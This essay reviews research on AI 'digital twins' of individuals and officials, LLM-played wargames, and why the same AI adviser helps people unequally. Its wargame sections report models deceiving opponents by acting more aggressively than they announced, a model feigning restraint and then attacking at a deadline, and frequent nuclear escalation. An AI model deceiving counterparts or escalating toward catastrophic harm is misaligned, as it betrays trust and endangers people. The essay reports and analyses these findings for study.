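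Researchers score a twin by asking it and the person the same new questions and comparing their answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, the largest possible error is 6, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. People sometimes answer the same question differently, and a twin can hardly be expected to match a person's answers better than the person does when asked again two weeks later. Many studies therefore divide the twin's accuracy by the person's consistency to get a normalised accuracy.

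*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reviews the best-known results. A team led by Olivier Toubia built twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to some 500 questions. The twins' raw accuracy was about 0.72 and their normalised accuracy was 0.88, which implies that the people's consistency with their own answers was about 0.82. A team led by Joon Sung Park built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. Their normalised accuracy was 0.83 on a survey of social attitudes but only 0.66 in economic games, where people make choices instead of stating opinions.

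### High accuracy with little individuality

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave Toubia's twins a harder test than the one that produced the 0.88 score. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, and compared the twins with versions of the model that were given less information about each person.

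| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers | Chance of ranking two people correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 | 50% |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 | 53% |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 | 55% |
| More than 500 past answers | 0.748 | 0.20 | 56% |

The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins who also did. It is 1 if they line up perfectly and 0 if there is no relation. The last column converts the correlation into the chance that the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of r gives a chance of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

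Accuracy can be high while the correlation is low because most people give fairly similar answers to most questions. If nearly everyone answers 4 or 5 out of 7, a model that always answers 4 will usually be close, but its answers won't show how people differ. A model given only the question achieved nearly nine-tenths of the twins' improvement over random answers. Normalising the score doesn't remove the gain that comes from the question alone.

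One of the two measures can also improve while the other stays the same. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics answers 3 for both, while the full twins answer 3 and 5. Both versions are off by one point each time, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control.

A whip would care far more about the correlation than the accuracy. If three of a coalition's 100 members are about to defect, a model that predicts loyalty for everyone is 97 per cent accurate but identifies none of the defectors.

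Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better correlations with twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, up to 0.59 for the best of 60 ways of building the twins. The new questions came from the same survey as the information given to the model, so many were probably similar to ones the person had already answered. Peng and colleagues' studies used new material, which is more like asking how a leader would respond to an offer that nobody has made. In the German study, raw records of past answers worked better than a written summary of the person, and the most informative three-quarters of the questions gave most of the benefit.

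### Too sensible and too alike

Digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes. The twins also showed more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they imitated. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports a vaccine scenario in which roughly 45 per cent of people typically refuse, but only 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of twins did, depending on the model. When people guess the number of African countries, their guesses tend to shift towards a number they have just seen, whereas the twins mostly gave the correct answer, 54.

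Newer models may be improving on this, but unevenly. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known quirks of human judgement, while the other five models each reproduced between 5 and 7.

A twin with these faults could badly mislead a negotiator. For example, the twin might accept a generous offer that the real leader would refuse out of pride. Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more accurate for people with moderate views, and that correlations were lower on political questions. A twin of a radical party's leader may therefore be less accurate than the average scores suggest.

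### What private history adds

The best evidence that private records help comes from business. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, used a quarterly survey in which chief financial officers (CFOs) rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. For each of 6,075 answers given between 2002 and 2025, the researchers told GPT-5.4 to play the CFO who gave it, on the date it was given, and to ignore anything later. The individual answers are confidential, so the model can't have read them in training.

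The twins explained 10 per cent of the variation in optimism for officers with no earlier answers on record, 33 per cent for those with one to three, and 49 per cent for those with more than three. These groups contain different people, so Graham and colleagues also reran the same 3,594 cases with parts of the prompt removed.

| What the twin could use | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Company profile and web search | 10% |
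| The officer's own past answers | 31% |
| All three | 38% |

The first row is roughly what any rival could assemble from public sources. Adding the private history nearly quadrupled the share explained. It also made the twins less alike, from only about a quarter of the real spread of opinion among twins of first-time respondents to about 90 per cent among twins with a history. The twins weren't simply repeating the officer's last answer, because their forecasts still helped to predict the new answer after the researchers controlled for the old one.

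The twins explained only 7 per cent of the variation in officers' answers about how much their own company's revenue would grow. Graham and colleagues point out that officers know about pending orders, cost pressures and changes of strategy that no public source or past survey contains. A twin of the farmers' leader might similarly learn from two past budget disputes that the leader threatens to quit and then stays, but it would have no record that the party's bank refused the party a loan on Tuesday.

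### Sounding like someone and judging like them

An intelligence service is more likely to have a leader's messages than their survey answers. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that an imitation built from conversations is easier to make convincing than useful.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI imitation of its lead author. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, by then an old model, access to an archive of 434,085 of messages, a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography. The author's friends then chatted with two hidden players and guessed which was really him. They chose the AI over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and over the author himself in 7 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Players also struggled in earlier tests without AI, picking out the person they knew in only 17 of 30 games.

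The friends who detected the twin noticed that it used too many emojis and rarely pushed back. One had called it incompetent and got no reply, whereas the real man "would've pushed back". This may be partly because the prompt told the model to stay on topic. But a negotiator would mainly use a twin to learn where the other side will push back. A spy would also have to build a twin without the autobiography used for this one.

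*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judgement more directly. The researchers built twins of 710 people from recorded video calls with strangers, had the twins hold simulated first conversations, and compared the results with how much the real people had liked each other. The simulated conversations predicted a pair's average liking with a correlation of 0.28, close to the 0.32 the same model got from reading the real conversation. The twins were much worse at individual judgement. They identified which person liked the other more in only 53 to 54 per cent of pairs, which could be chance. The people's past ratings of other strangers did slightly better, at 56 per cent.

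In a planned test, making the twins sound more like their owners made no clear difference. In a later, exploratory test, it cut the correlation from 0.28 to 0.09, partly because the altered twins kept repeating themselves. A service with ten years of a leader's phone calls could therefore imitate the way the leader talks very well without getting any better at predicting what the leader will accept.

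### Politicians, central bankers and judges

Researchers have tested imitations of several kinds of public official, nearly all built from public records. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) gave models each member's name, party, country and similar facts, along with anonymised speeches about each proposal. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used members' tweets. Two other papers imitated the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (Helm and Dassori, 2026) built twins of 17 policymakers from their speeches, testimony and meeting transcripts, and *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) had simulated members debate and vote.

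| Decisions | Twins' score | A simple rule's score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 47 votes | 0.79 | 0.67 (always vote for) | Kreutner and colleagues |
| US Congress, 13 bills | 0.87 | Sometimes higher (follow the party) | Helm and colleagues |
| Interest rates, 2022–2025 | 0.69 | 0.78 (repeat the last decision) | Helm and Dassori |
| Interest rates, 2023–2024 | 0.94 | 0.75 (repeat the last decision) | Hou and colleagues |

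The European scores measure accuracy by counting both missed votes and false alarms, and the others are shares of correct predictions. The scores for repeating the last decision come from the Federal Reserve's record of raising, holding or cutting rates.

Hou and colleagues' result looks the most impressive, with 15 of 16 meetings predicted correctly, but the simple rule of repeating the last decision got 12. Helm and Dassori's twins did worse than that rule but better than always predicting no change, which would have scored 0.47. Their index also tended to move about three quarters ahead of the actual rate, and repeating the last decision is less useful that far ahead. The twins placed the policymakers in roughly the order of their reputations for favouring high or low rates, but a plain average of each one's public statements did this equally well.

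The congressional score is less useful to a whip than it looks, because Helm and colleagues' method learned from most members' votes on a bill before predicting the rest. Nobody has those votes in advance.

The European test had no such help. The best model got a political group's majority position right 86 per cent of the time, but it almost never predicted an abstention and did worst with groups on the far left and far right. The most useful fact about a member was their national party, so the public twins had mostly learned the party line, which a rival's whips already know. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which describes party twins assembled from individual lawmakers' records, also warns that recorded votes may reflect party discipline more than a member's own position. A twin trained on the votes of a member who has long followed the party has little evidence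 for predicting when that member will rebel.

Simulated judges can seem realistic without behaving like real ones. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) simulated the questions that American Supreme Court justices ask lawyers. People who compared questions for realism favoured the best simulation in 56 per cent of its comparisons and the real justices in 41 per cent of theirs. But even after repeated runs, no simulation fully covered more than 41 per cent of the legal issues raised in court. When a lawyer suddenly argued for the other side, the simulated justices objected less than a tenth of the time.

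Real judges can also be less consistent than a model predicts. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o a mock war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided. The judges were more lenient when the defendant seemed sympathetic, although this was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless. It was playing a generic judge rather than imitating a particular one, but a lawyer who relied on it to predict these judges would have left out appeals to sympathy, which influenced their decisions.

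### Simulated electorates

A party usually needs to predict how voters will behave on average, which is easier than predicting one voter because individual errors partly cancel. In Graham and colleagues' study, the twins explained 27 per cent of the variation in the officers' single answers. The twins' quarterly average and a consumer confidence index together explained about 72 per cent of the variation in the officers' average, and the index added almost nothing.

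As with teams of agents, adding more twins doesn't remove the errors they share. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average differed from that of the people they imitated by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. For a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, an error of that size would be about 18 percentage points, roughly the sampling error of a poll of eight people chosen at random. Models should do better on voting intentions, since their training data includes many polls, but a party would be unwise to replace a survey of 1,000 voters with a million twins.

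Real data can correct part of a shared error. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), of the consultancy PwC, used ten simulated residents of the United Arab Emirates to predict how Covid restrictions changed people's movements. The raw predictions had an average error of 78 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted the predictions using a year of real data, the error fell to 26 points, compared with 32 for a standard statistical model. The simulation did better for workplaces, shops and parks, and worse for homes, groceries and public transport. With so few simulated people and dates, these results are only suggestive.

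Twins have more trouble with novel events than with familiar questions. Peng and colleagues' twins strongly preferred the default option in a classic experiment that was probably in the model's training data, but not in a new experiment designed to produce the same effect. Zhang and Ma told twins the date and what was happening in the pandemic, but for most models this barely changed how accurately the twins predicted people's answers. A party that wants to predict how voters will react to a new scandal needs twins that respond to information about current events.

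*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites FlockVote, an election simulator that reproduced the outcome of the 2024 American presidential election. But its results varied from one model to another, and a random guess between the two major candidates would have had a 50% chance of being right.

The side with better private polling gains most from a simulated electorate, because it can correct the simulation against more answers from real voters. A new party may have no such answers to use.

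### What an opponent's records are worth

The studies of survey panels and financial officers give a rough range for how much personal records add. In Peng and colleagues' test, going from demographic facts to more than 500 past answers raised the chance of ranking two people correctly by about 2 percentage points, from 55 to 56 per cent after rounding. In Graham and colleagues' test, adding past answers to public information raised that chance, calculated with the same formula, by about 11 points, from 60 to 71 per cent.

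The difference probably arose because the records of Peng and colleagues' participants contained answers to hundreds of questions about other things, while the financial officers' records contained several earlier answers to the same question. An intelligence service with a leader's messages should therefore look for past decisions of the same kind, such as responses to earlier ultimatums, and worry less about vocabulary and jokes.

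In the earlier example of a prime minister deciding whether to call an election, a forecast that was right 60 per cent of the time was worth 1 point, and one that was right 71 per cent of the time would be worth about 2. Private history would therefore double the twin's value. This is probably optimistic for a real leader, because a financial officer can fill in the same survey every quarter, while a leader may face a coalition crisis twice in a career.

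Governments that can intercept messages have an advantage in collecting such records, and so do a leader's long-term allies. A party that has spent ten years in coalition with the farmers has watched their leader settle dozens of disputes, and it may have minutes of the meetings. The twin it builds of that leader could be better than one an intelligence service builds from a year of phone calls. But if the service hears on one of those calls that the leader has already decided to walk out, it doesn't need a twin to predict that decision.

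## Running wargames against simulated opponents

A simulated twin of the farmers' leader can respond to one proposal, but in a coalition crisis each party keeps reacting to the others' moves. A wargame is a structured simulation of a conflict or crisis in which players take the roles of those involved and respond to each other. Armies have used wargames since the early 19th century, and until recently they needed a person for each role. Language models can now play any role, so a government or party can run the same crisis a thousand times.

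### From a scenario to a summary

Suppose a government wants to know what would happen if its coast guard expelled a neighbour's fishing boats from disputed waters. A designer first writes a scenario that gives the date, each side's nearby ships and what each side knows. The wording can influence the result. If the scenario calls the boats an invasion fleet, the models will probably respond more aggressively than if it calls them trawlers.

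The designer then assigns roles, such as the neighbour's president, the head of its navy and an ally's foreign minister. Each role gets a prompt with its powers, its private information and perhaps a goal. A twin of a real person can fill a role if there are enough records of that person, but any faults in the twin will carry over into the game.

On each turn, players choose from a list of moves or write their own. They may move in sequence, with one side reacting to the other's last move, or simultaneously, when each has to predict what the other will do.

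Adjudication determines the outcome of the players' moves. If the coast guard tries to board a trawler and a navy ship blocks the way, the organizers can use a rulebook with dice, a computer simulation or another language model to decide whether the boarding succeeds. A language model is quick and can handle moves that no rulebook covers. A few seminars at the US Army War College have tried this, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal. But James Moorhouse, a wargame designer in Australia, warns in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) that models give rulings that sound right but are wrong. Every later turn then builds on the error.

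The scaffold resets the game and replays it with new dice rolls or different starting conditions. A thousand long games produce more text than anybody can read, so a model has to summarise them, and it may overlook the decision that mattered. The US Naval War College tried AI analysis tools in Global 21, a game with more than 700 human participants. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that such tools can struggle to judge how important a player's decision was and to separate major developments from noise.

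### Systems built for governments

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does much of its work for the American military, has built two of the best-documented systems. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* describes both. GenWar puts a chatbot in front of AFSIM, a detailed military simulation that can take a team of specialists a month or more to set up. The user describes a battle in ordinary language, and the chatbot turns this into settings within minutes. AFSIM still calculates the outcome. It rejects impossible inputs, such as aircraft landing on the moon, but would not catch a plausible mistake, such as 12 ships where the user meant 2.

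The other system, SAGE (Strategic AI Gaming Engine), replaces the players. In its simplest form, it simulates a National Security Council meeting in which some or all of the members are chatbots. It can also play a player's staff, foreign governments, the enemy's leaders and the adjudicator. One person can play alone, or the software can play every part and run hundreds of games in days. James Miller, an assistant director of APL and a former senior Pentagon official, admitted in 2025 that the all-AI version "loves to go off the rails".

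Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative Wargaming* says that the laboratory is creating personas to model adversaries' decisions. APL was also preparing to move its wargaming tools to secret networks and connect them to classified data about adversaries. Two states that used the same model in this way would play against different simulated opponents, and the state with better data on its adversaries might have the more realistic opponent.

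*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes games that the CIA designed with In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. People played alongside or against personas run by language models.

American examples dominate this list partly because American institutions publish much more about their games than those in other countries do. In 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an AI commander for large computer wargames. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) writes that professional games have rarely, if ever, used language models as independent players outside experimental settings, and links to NATO's Joint Warfare Centre as an example of such a setting.

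### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software simulated an accident by replacing a choice with a more aggressive one, and it told only the side that had made the choice.

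| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

The wins do not include games that models played against themselves. The 14 per cent for GPT-5.2 represents two cases, both accidents that happened after it had chosen a less extreme option. Gemini chose all-out war once.

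The models never chose any of the eight options that conceded something. Their mildest action was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne (2026) also reports in *Shall we play a game?* that after one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The models also deceived each other. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. Once the conflict turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time throughout, so opponents had no reliable pattern to learn.

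GPT-5.2's record matters most to anyone using a model to simulate a foreign leader, because its behaviour changed when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games it was so restrained that opponents learned to ignore it, but under a deadline it could show restraint for most of the game and then launch a large nuclear attack on the last turn. A ministry that had tested it only in open-ended games would have wrongly expected it to stay restrained under a deadline. Gemini made this mistake during play when it cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing down, shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked.

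However, there were few games, and GPT-5.2's record would change by this much about 6 per cent of the time even if the deadline made no difference. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which may have caused part of the change. No human teams played the same games for comparison.

### Where escalation comes from

Earlier experiments had also found that models escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reviews two of them. Rivera and colleagues had five models play national decision-makers. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful ones were more common. Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

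In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected to see the same. They put two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a disputed border and let the AI players set their own aims. The two sides avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the two sides fought a nuclear war.

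Models may learn to escalate from their training data. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, two specialists in nuclear policy, argue that this data contains much more writing about coercion and deterrence than about how to calm a crisis. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives matter more. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list that included nuclear strikes, and this difference might have affected how much they escalated.

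They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. If they ran the first version three times without a nuclear attack, for example, a true attack rate of 63 per cent would still produce that result one time in twenty. They also cite Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulations. In Payne's paper, that figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts, although according to Payne's own summary, almost all games included tactical use.

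If the objective matters this much, whoever writes the prompt can decide the outcome without meaning to. For example, if the government in the fishing dispute tells the neighbour's simulated president to "regain control of the waters", a thousand games may end in fighting because of that phrase.

### People against a simulated opponent

A prompt can also restrain a model. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University held in November 2025. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers played the allies, and ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, played Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard with a naval escort. The game covered about 24 hours in five turns.

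The prompt gave weights to Russia's priorities and institutions, and penalised options that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way. It also protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. In response, some attachés wanted to keep pushing, while others feared losing the public argument.

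The attachés and outside experts on Russia recognised this mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable force, but found the model too logical. It never made a nuclear threat, arranged a call between leaders or reacted disproportionately, and it seemed to apply steady pressure whatever NATO did. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which rewarded caution and described Russia's institutions but not Putin's personality or attitude to risk. An intelligence service with good records of the leader could try to add those details. The experts judged plausibility from experience, and no human team played Russia in the same scenario, so it is unknown whether people would have done better.

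A larger contest between people and software began on 1 December 2026 and runs until 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet. American service members, civilian officials and contractors play online against an AI opponent in scenarios with drone swarms and aircraft carriers. The Marine Corps announced the tournament in a message of 14 October, which Harper (2026) quotes in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*.

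The message uses the term "Super Intelligence", which Harper explains is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The opponent comes from Strategy Robot, a company founded by Tuomas Sandholm, who co-created the poker program Libratus. According to the message, the opponent uses computational game theory. Only the tool that helps players review their games afterwards uses a language model.

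The tournament will therefore provide little evidence about language models as opponents. It will also provide little evidence about political bargaining, because the game software deals mainly with tactics and operations, according to Marine Corps University. In the university's other wargaming tournament, each pair of competitors plays two games at once, and each competitor plays one side in the first game and the other side in the second, so neither benefits from an unbalanced scenario. Experiments with language models could copy this design.

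### What a thousand runs can show

Running a wargame many times can reveal rare outcomes. If a chain of events happens in one game in 200, ten runs have a 5 per cent chance of producing it and a thousand have a 99 per cent chance. In the fishing dispute, one such chain might begin with an ally's ship colliding with a trawler. The government can then ask its coast guard how it would respond to the collision, even if nobody knows how likely it is.

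Running that many games doesn't have to be expensive. Payne's games averaged about 37,000 words of reasoning. Generating that much text would cost about $1.50 at GPT-5.6 Sol's list price, not counting hidden reasoning or the text the models read.

More runs are much less useful for predicting what will actually happen, because the runs share errors, just as teams of similar agents do. Suppose the government wants to know how many days the neighbour would hold out. If each run's error has variance s² and the errors of any two runs have correlation r, squaring the formula for those teams gives the variance of the average of n runs:

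s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

At r = 0.3, going from 10 runs to 1,000 lowers the variance only from 0.37s² to 0.30s².

The spread between the runs reflects only the part of the error that differs from run to run, so an analyst who calculates a margin of error from that spread will be far too confident. The table assumes that r is 0.3 and that a single run is typically wrong by 10 days.

| Runs | Typical error of the average | Error that the spread between runs suggests |
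|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 days | 2.6 days |
| 100 | 5.5 days | 0.8 days |
| 1,000 | 5.5 days | 0.3 days |
| 10,000 | 5.5 days | 0.1 days |

If the correlation between runs, r, is 0.3, the real error after 1,000 runs is about 20 times the apparent one. A minister who sees "34.2 days, plus or minus 0.3" will probably trust it more than an adviser's guess of "a month or so", although the guess may be just as good. Nobody seems to have measured r for wargames, so the value used here is only an illustration, and r could easily be higher when one model plays every part from the same scenario.

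Shared errors do less harm when the government compares two plans. If the model makes the neighbour hold out five days too long under both plans, the estimated difference between them is still correct. But the comparison is skewed if the size of the error depends on the plan. A model that exaggerates how leaders react to force will make boarding the trawlers look worse than it is, while its estimate for a trade ban may be about right.

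The best way to reduce shared errors is to change what the runs have in common. The government could rewrite the scenario, remove the president's objective or use a different model. Payne's three models behaved so differently that a ministry with only one of them would mostly have learned about that model. The government could therefore learn more from ten games with each of several models and a few with human players than from ten thousand games with one model.

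### When both sides ask the same model

Rivals who share a model can also ask it what it would advise the other side. Suppose a government must hold a vote of confidence this week or next, and the opposition can bring all its members to parliament in only one of those weeks. If the opposition prepares for the right week, the government gains nothing. Otherwise, the government gains 3 points from a vote this week, or 2 from a vote next week, after bad economic figures come out.

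The model will probably recommend this week to the government. The opposition can work that out by giving its own copy of the model the government's side of the problem. The table shows the government's average gain.

| Government's choice | Opposition tosses a coin | Opposition prepares for this week | Opposition prepares for next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always this week | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| This week 80% of the time | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
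| Always next week | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| This week 40% of the time | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Always choosing this week scores best against an opposition that guesses and worst against one that has asked the model. The strategy in the last row guarantees 1.2 points whatever the opposition does. It chooses the less valuable week more often because the opposition has more reason to guard the other one. A government that wants to randomise should use dice, because language models tend to favour particular numbers when asked for a random one.

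Private information can be worth more than randomising. If the government learns that the bad figures will come out a month late, a vote next week is also worth 3 points, and its copy of the model can now recommend next week. If the opposition hasn't heard about the delay, its copy will still predict a vote this week, and the government gains all 3 points.

Extra compute can help too, but thinking further ahead than the opponent isn't always an advantage. A government that expects the opposition to prepare for this week can choose next week and gain 2 points, but it gains nothing if the opposition has predicted that reasoning. Extra compute is more useful when there are many possible moves, because it may find a good one that the opposition's smaller search never considered.

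In practice, a rival's prediction will be less reliable than in this example. The rival doesn't know the other side's prompt or scaffold, the model may answer differently each time, and leaders often ignore advice. Even so, the attachés in Wolfe's game noticed a pattern within five turns without having the prompt. In Payne's games, Claude's forecasts of the opponent's next action were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000, but all three models could fail badly when a deadline changed the opponent's behaviour. Payne's design includes only three games between copies of the same model, too few to show whether a model predicts itself better than it predicts other models.

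Predictable advice can also help rivals who want to agree. If two coalition partners each ask the same model for a fair division of ministries and get similar answers, they have an obvious compromise to settle on. Either partner may still cheat by giving the model a slanted account of its own contribution.

### Whether governments should rely on the results

In War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by language models as wargaming. They say wargames need human players because researchers use the games to study how people decide, such as which intelligence a player ignores or whether working in a team makes players more aggressive.

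Cohen adds that human players hold grudges, forget things and know far less than a language model does. Designers can imitate some of this. The Chinese team reportedly limited its AI commander's memory to make it forget as people do, and a prompt can give a simulated president a grudge. But Cohen points out that it is unclear what people forget or how much, so a designer wouldn't know what to imitate. Cohen also doubts that a model would keep a game's secrets, which would matter a great deal if the scenario contained a government's real plans.

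Better models won't necessarily resolve these objections. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning and will one day surpass it. A model that plans better than any general could be an excellent adviser but still imitate a bad planner poorly. Wolfe's experts similarly complained that a model playing the Kremlin was too logical. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), there is also no method for checking whether a model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

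People who build these games mostly defend a narrower use. Andrew Mara of APL told Breaking Defense that the aim is to find outliers and recurring patterns that people should then think about, not to find "the answer". Moorhouse recommends running many quick AI games, then a few human games on the branches that matter. On this view, much of what designers call best practice, such as running one game with one group of players, was a way to save money.

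Human games are weak evidence too. League and Dawson point out that most are run only a few times with many uncontrolled variables, and that games push players to act when real leaders might wait. Neither one game with twelve retired officials nor a thousand games with a model gives a trustworthy probability of war, though the officials could at least explain why they backed down.

Without simulated opponents, an opposition party or a small state often couldn't run a wargame at all. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that wider access to these tools would bring more varied ideas into foreign policy. A party with six researchers can't assemble a group of former ministers and generals, but it can use SAGE's basic approach in an afternoon with an AI subscription.

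Large institutions may save less than they expect from simulating opponents. The simulation and AI tools in Global 21 needed more computing equipment, specialists and space, according to Compton and colleagues. Turn Zero adds that building the game usually took less time than agreeing on the question with the sponsor, getting approvals and waiting for someone to act on the report. A model that plays games quickly doesn't shorten those steps.

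## Why people get different results from the same adviser

Two people can have the same model, scaffold and token budget and still get help of very different value. Suppose the government plans to close 300 rural post offices, and two small opposition parties each have one aide with the same subscription. The first aide asks for a campaign against the closures. The second asks what the party should do about them, so the model could advise it to keep quiet and talk about hospitals instead.

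The aides may also differ in how much context they give the model. If one mentions that the party's own spokesman praised the closures two years ago, the model's plan can account for the embarrassment. The model might then suggest a court challenge, which an aide who knows that the deadline passed in March will reject. If a petition, a rally and an amendment all look reasonable but the party has staff for only one, the aide has to choose. Aides also have to know when to ignore the model altogether, which may be right for someone who grew up in one of the villages but probably isn't for someone who merely dislikes the advice.

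Political parties haven't tested these skills in a controlled trial, but small businesses have come fairly close.

### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, studied 640 small business owners in Kenya between May and November 2023. The owners were 26 on average, and many sold food, clothes or farm produce. The researchers gave 322 of them, chosen at random, a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. The other 318 got links to free business guides, which they hardly seem to have used.

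The assistant had instructions to ask about the business, offer three to five cheap and practical suggestions, and explain any of them further if the owner typed its number. The researchers warned owners that some advice might be wrong and encouraged them to describe their situation in detail. Four further surveys then asked owners about their sales and profits.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, reports that owners whose businesses had performed below the median did nearly 10 per cent worse with the assistant than similar owners without it. Those above the median may have done over 15 per cent better. The evidence for the loss is stronger (p = 0.02 after a correction for multiple tests, against 0.09 for the gain), and the difference between the groups is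 also significant (p = 0.02). If both figures are right, an above-median owner who used to earn twice as much as a below-median rival would earn about 2.6 times as much once both had the assistant.

The two groups used the assistant in much the same way. The median owner sent it nine messages in the weaker group and eight in the stronger group, and both groups received a median of 15 suggestions on similar topics. Previous experience with ChatGPT made no clear difference. Both groups seem to have acted on the advice, since owners tended to use words from the assistant's answers when they described what they had changed.

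The owners differed in which suggestions they carried out. About 53 per cent of the weaker owners with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising among their changes, compared with 41 per cent of those without it. Stronger owners mentioned them about as often (50 per cent with the assistant and 55 per cent without), so the usual explanation, that this generic advice cut the weaker owners' margins or raised their costs, is incomplete. A discount may do more harm to a business that was already struggling.

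The stronger owners' other changes were more specific. HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* describes one who added gaming accessories to an internet café and another who used the assistant to plan for power cuts. When describing their changes, stronger owners with the assistant used about a fifth more uncommon words, such as "headphones" or "rabbit", while weaker owners used no more than before. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

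Two of the conversations that Otis and colleagues published show how this might happen. A milk seller from the weaker group mostly replied with numbers from the assistant's lists, tried selling other dairy products, and returned to the assistant when customers didn't like them. Before trying anything, the owner of a fast-food stall, from the stronger group, objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that the stall's customers couldn't afford higher prices. The assistant then suggested cheap local ingredients and smaller portions. Two conversations are weak evidence, but the stall owner got better advice by giving context and rejecting a bad suggestion in the same message.

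Owners reported their own sales and profits. GPT-4 is also very old now. A current model's suggestions would probably include fewer bad ones, so a poor choice among them would do less harm.

### Where novices gain most

In many other trials, by contrast, AI helped the weakest performers most. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of 5,172 customer-support agents. An AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by roughly 30 to 34 per cent among novices and less skilled agents. The most experienced agents gained little, and the quality of their work occasionally fell, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a similar levelling effect in professional writing.

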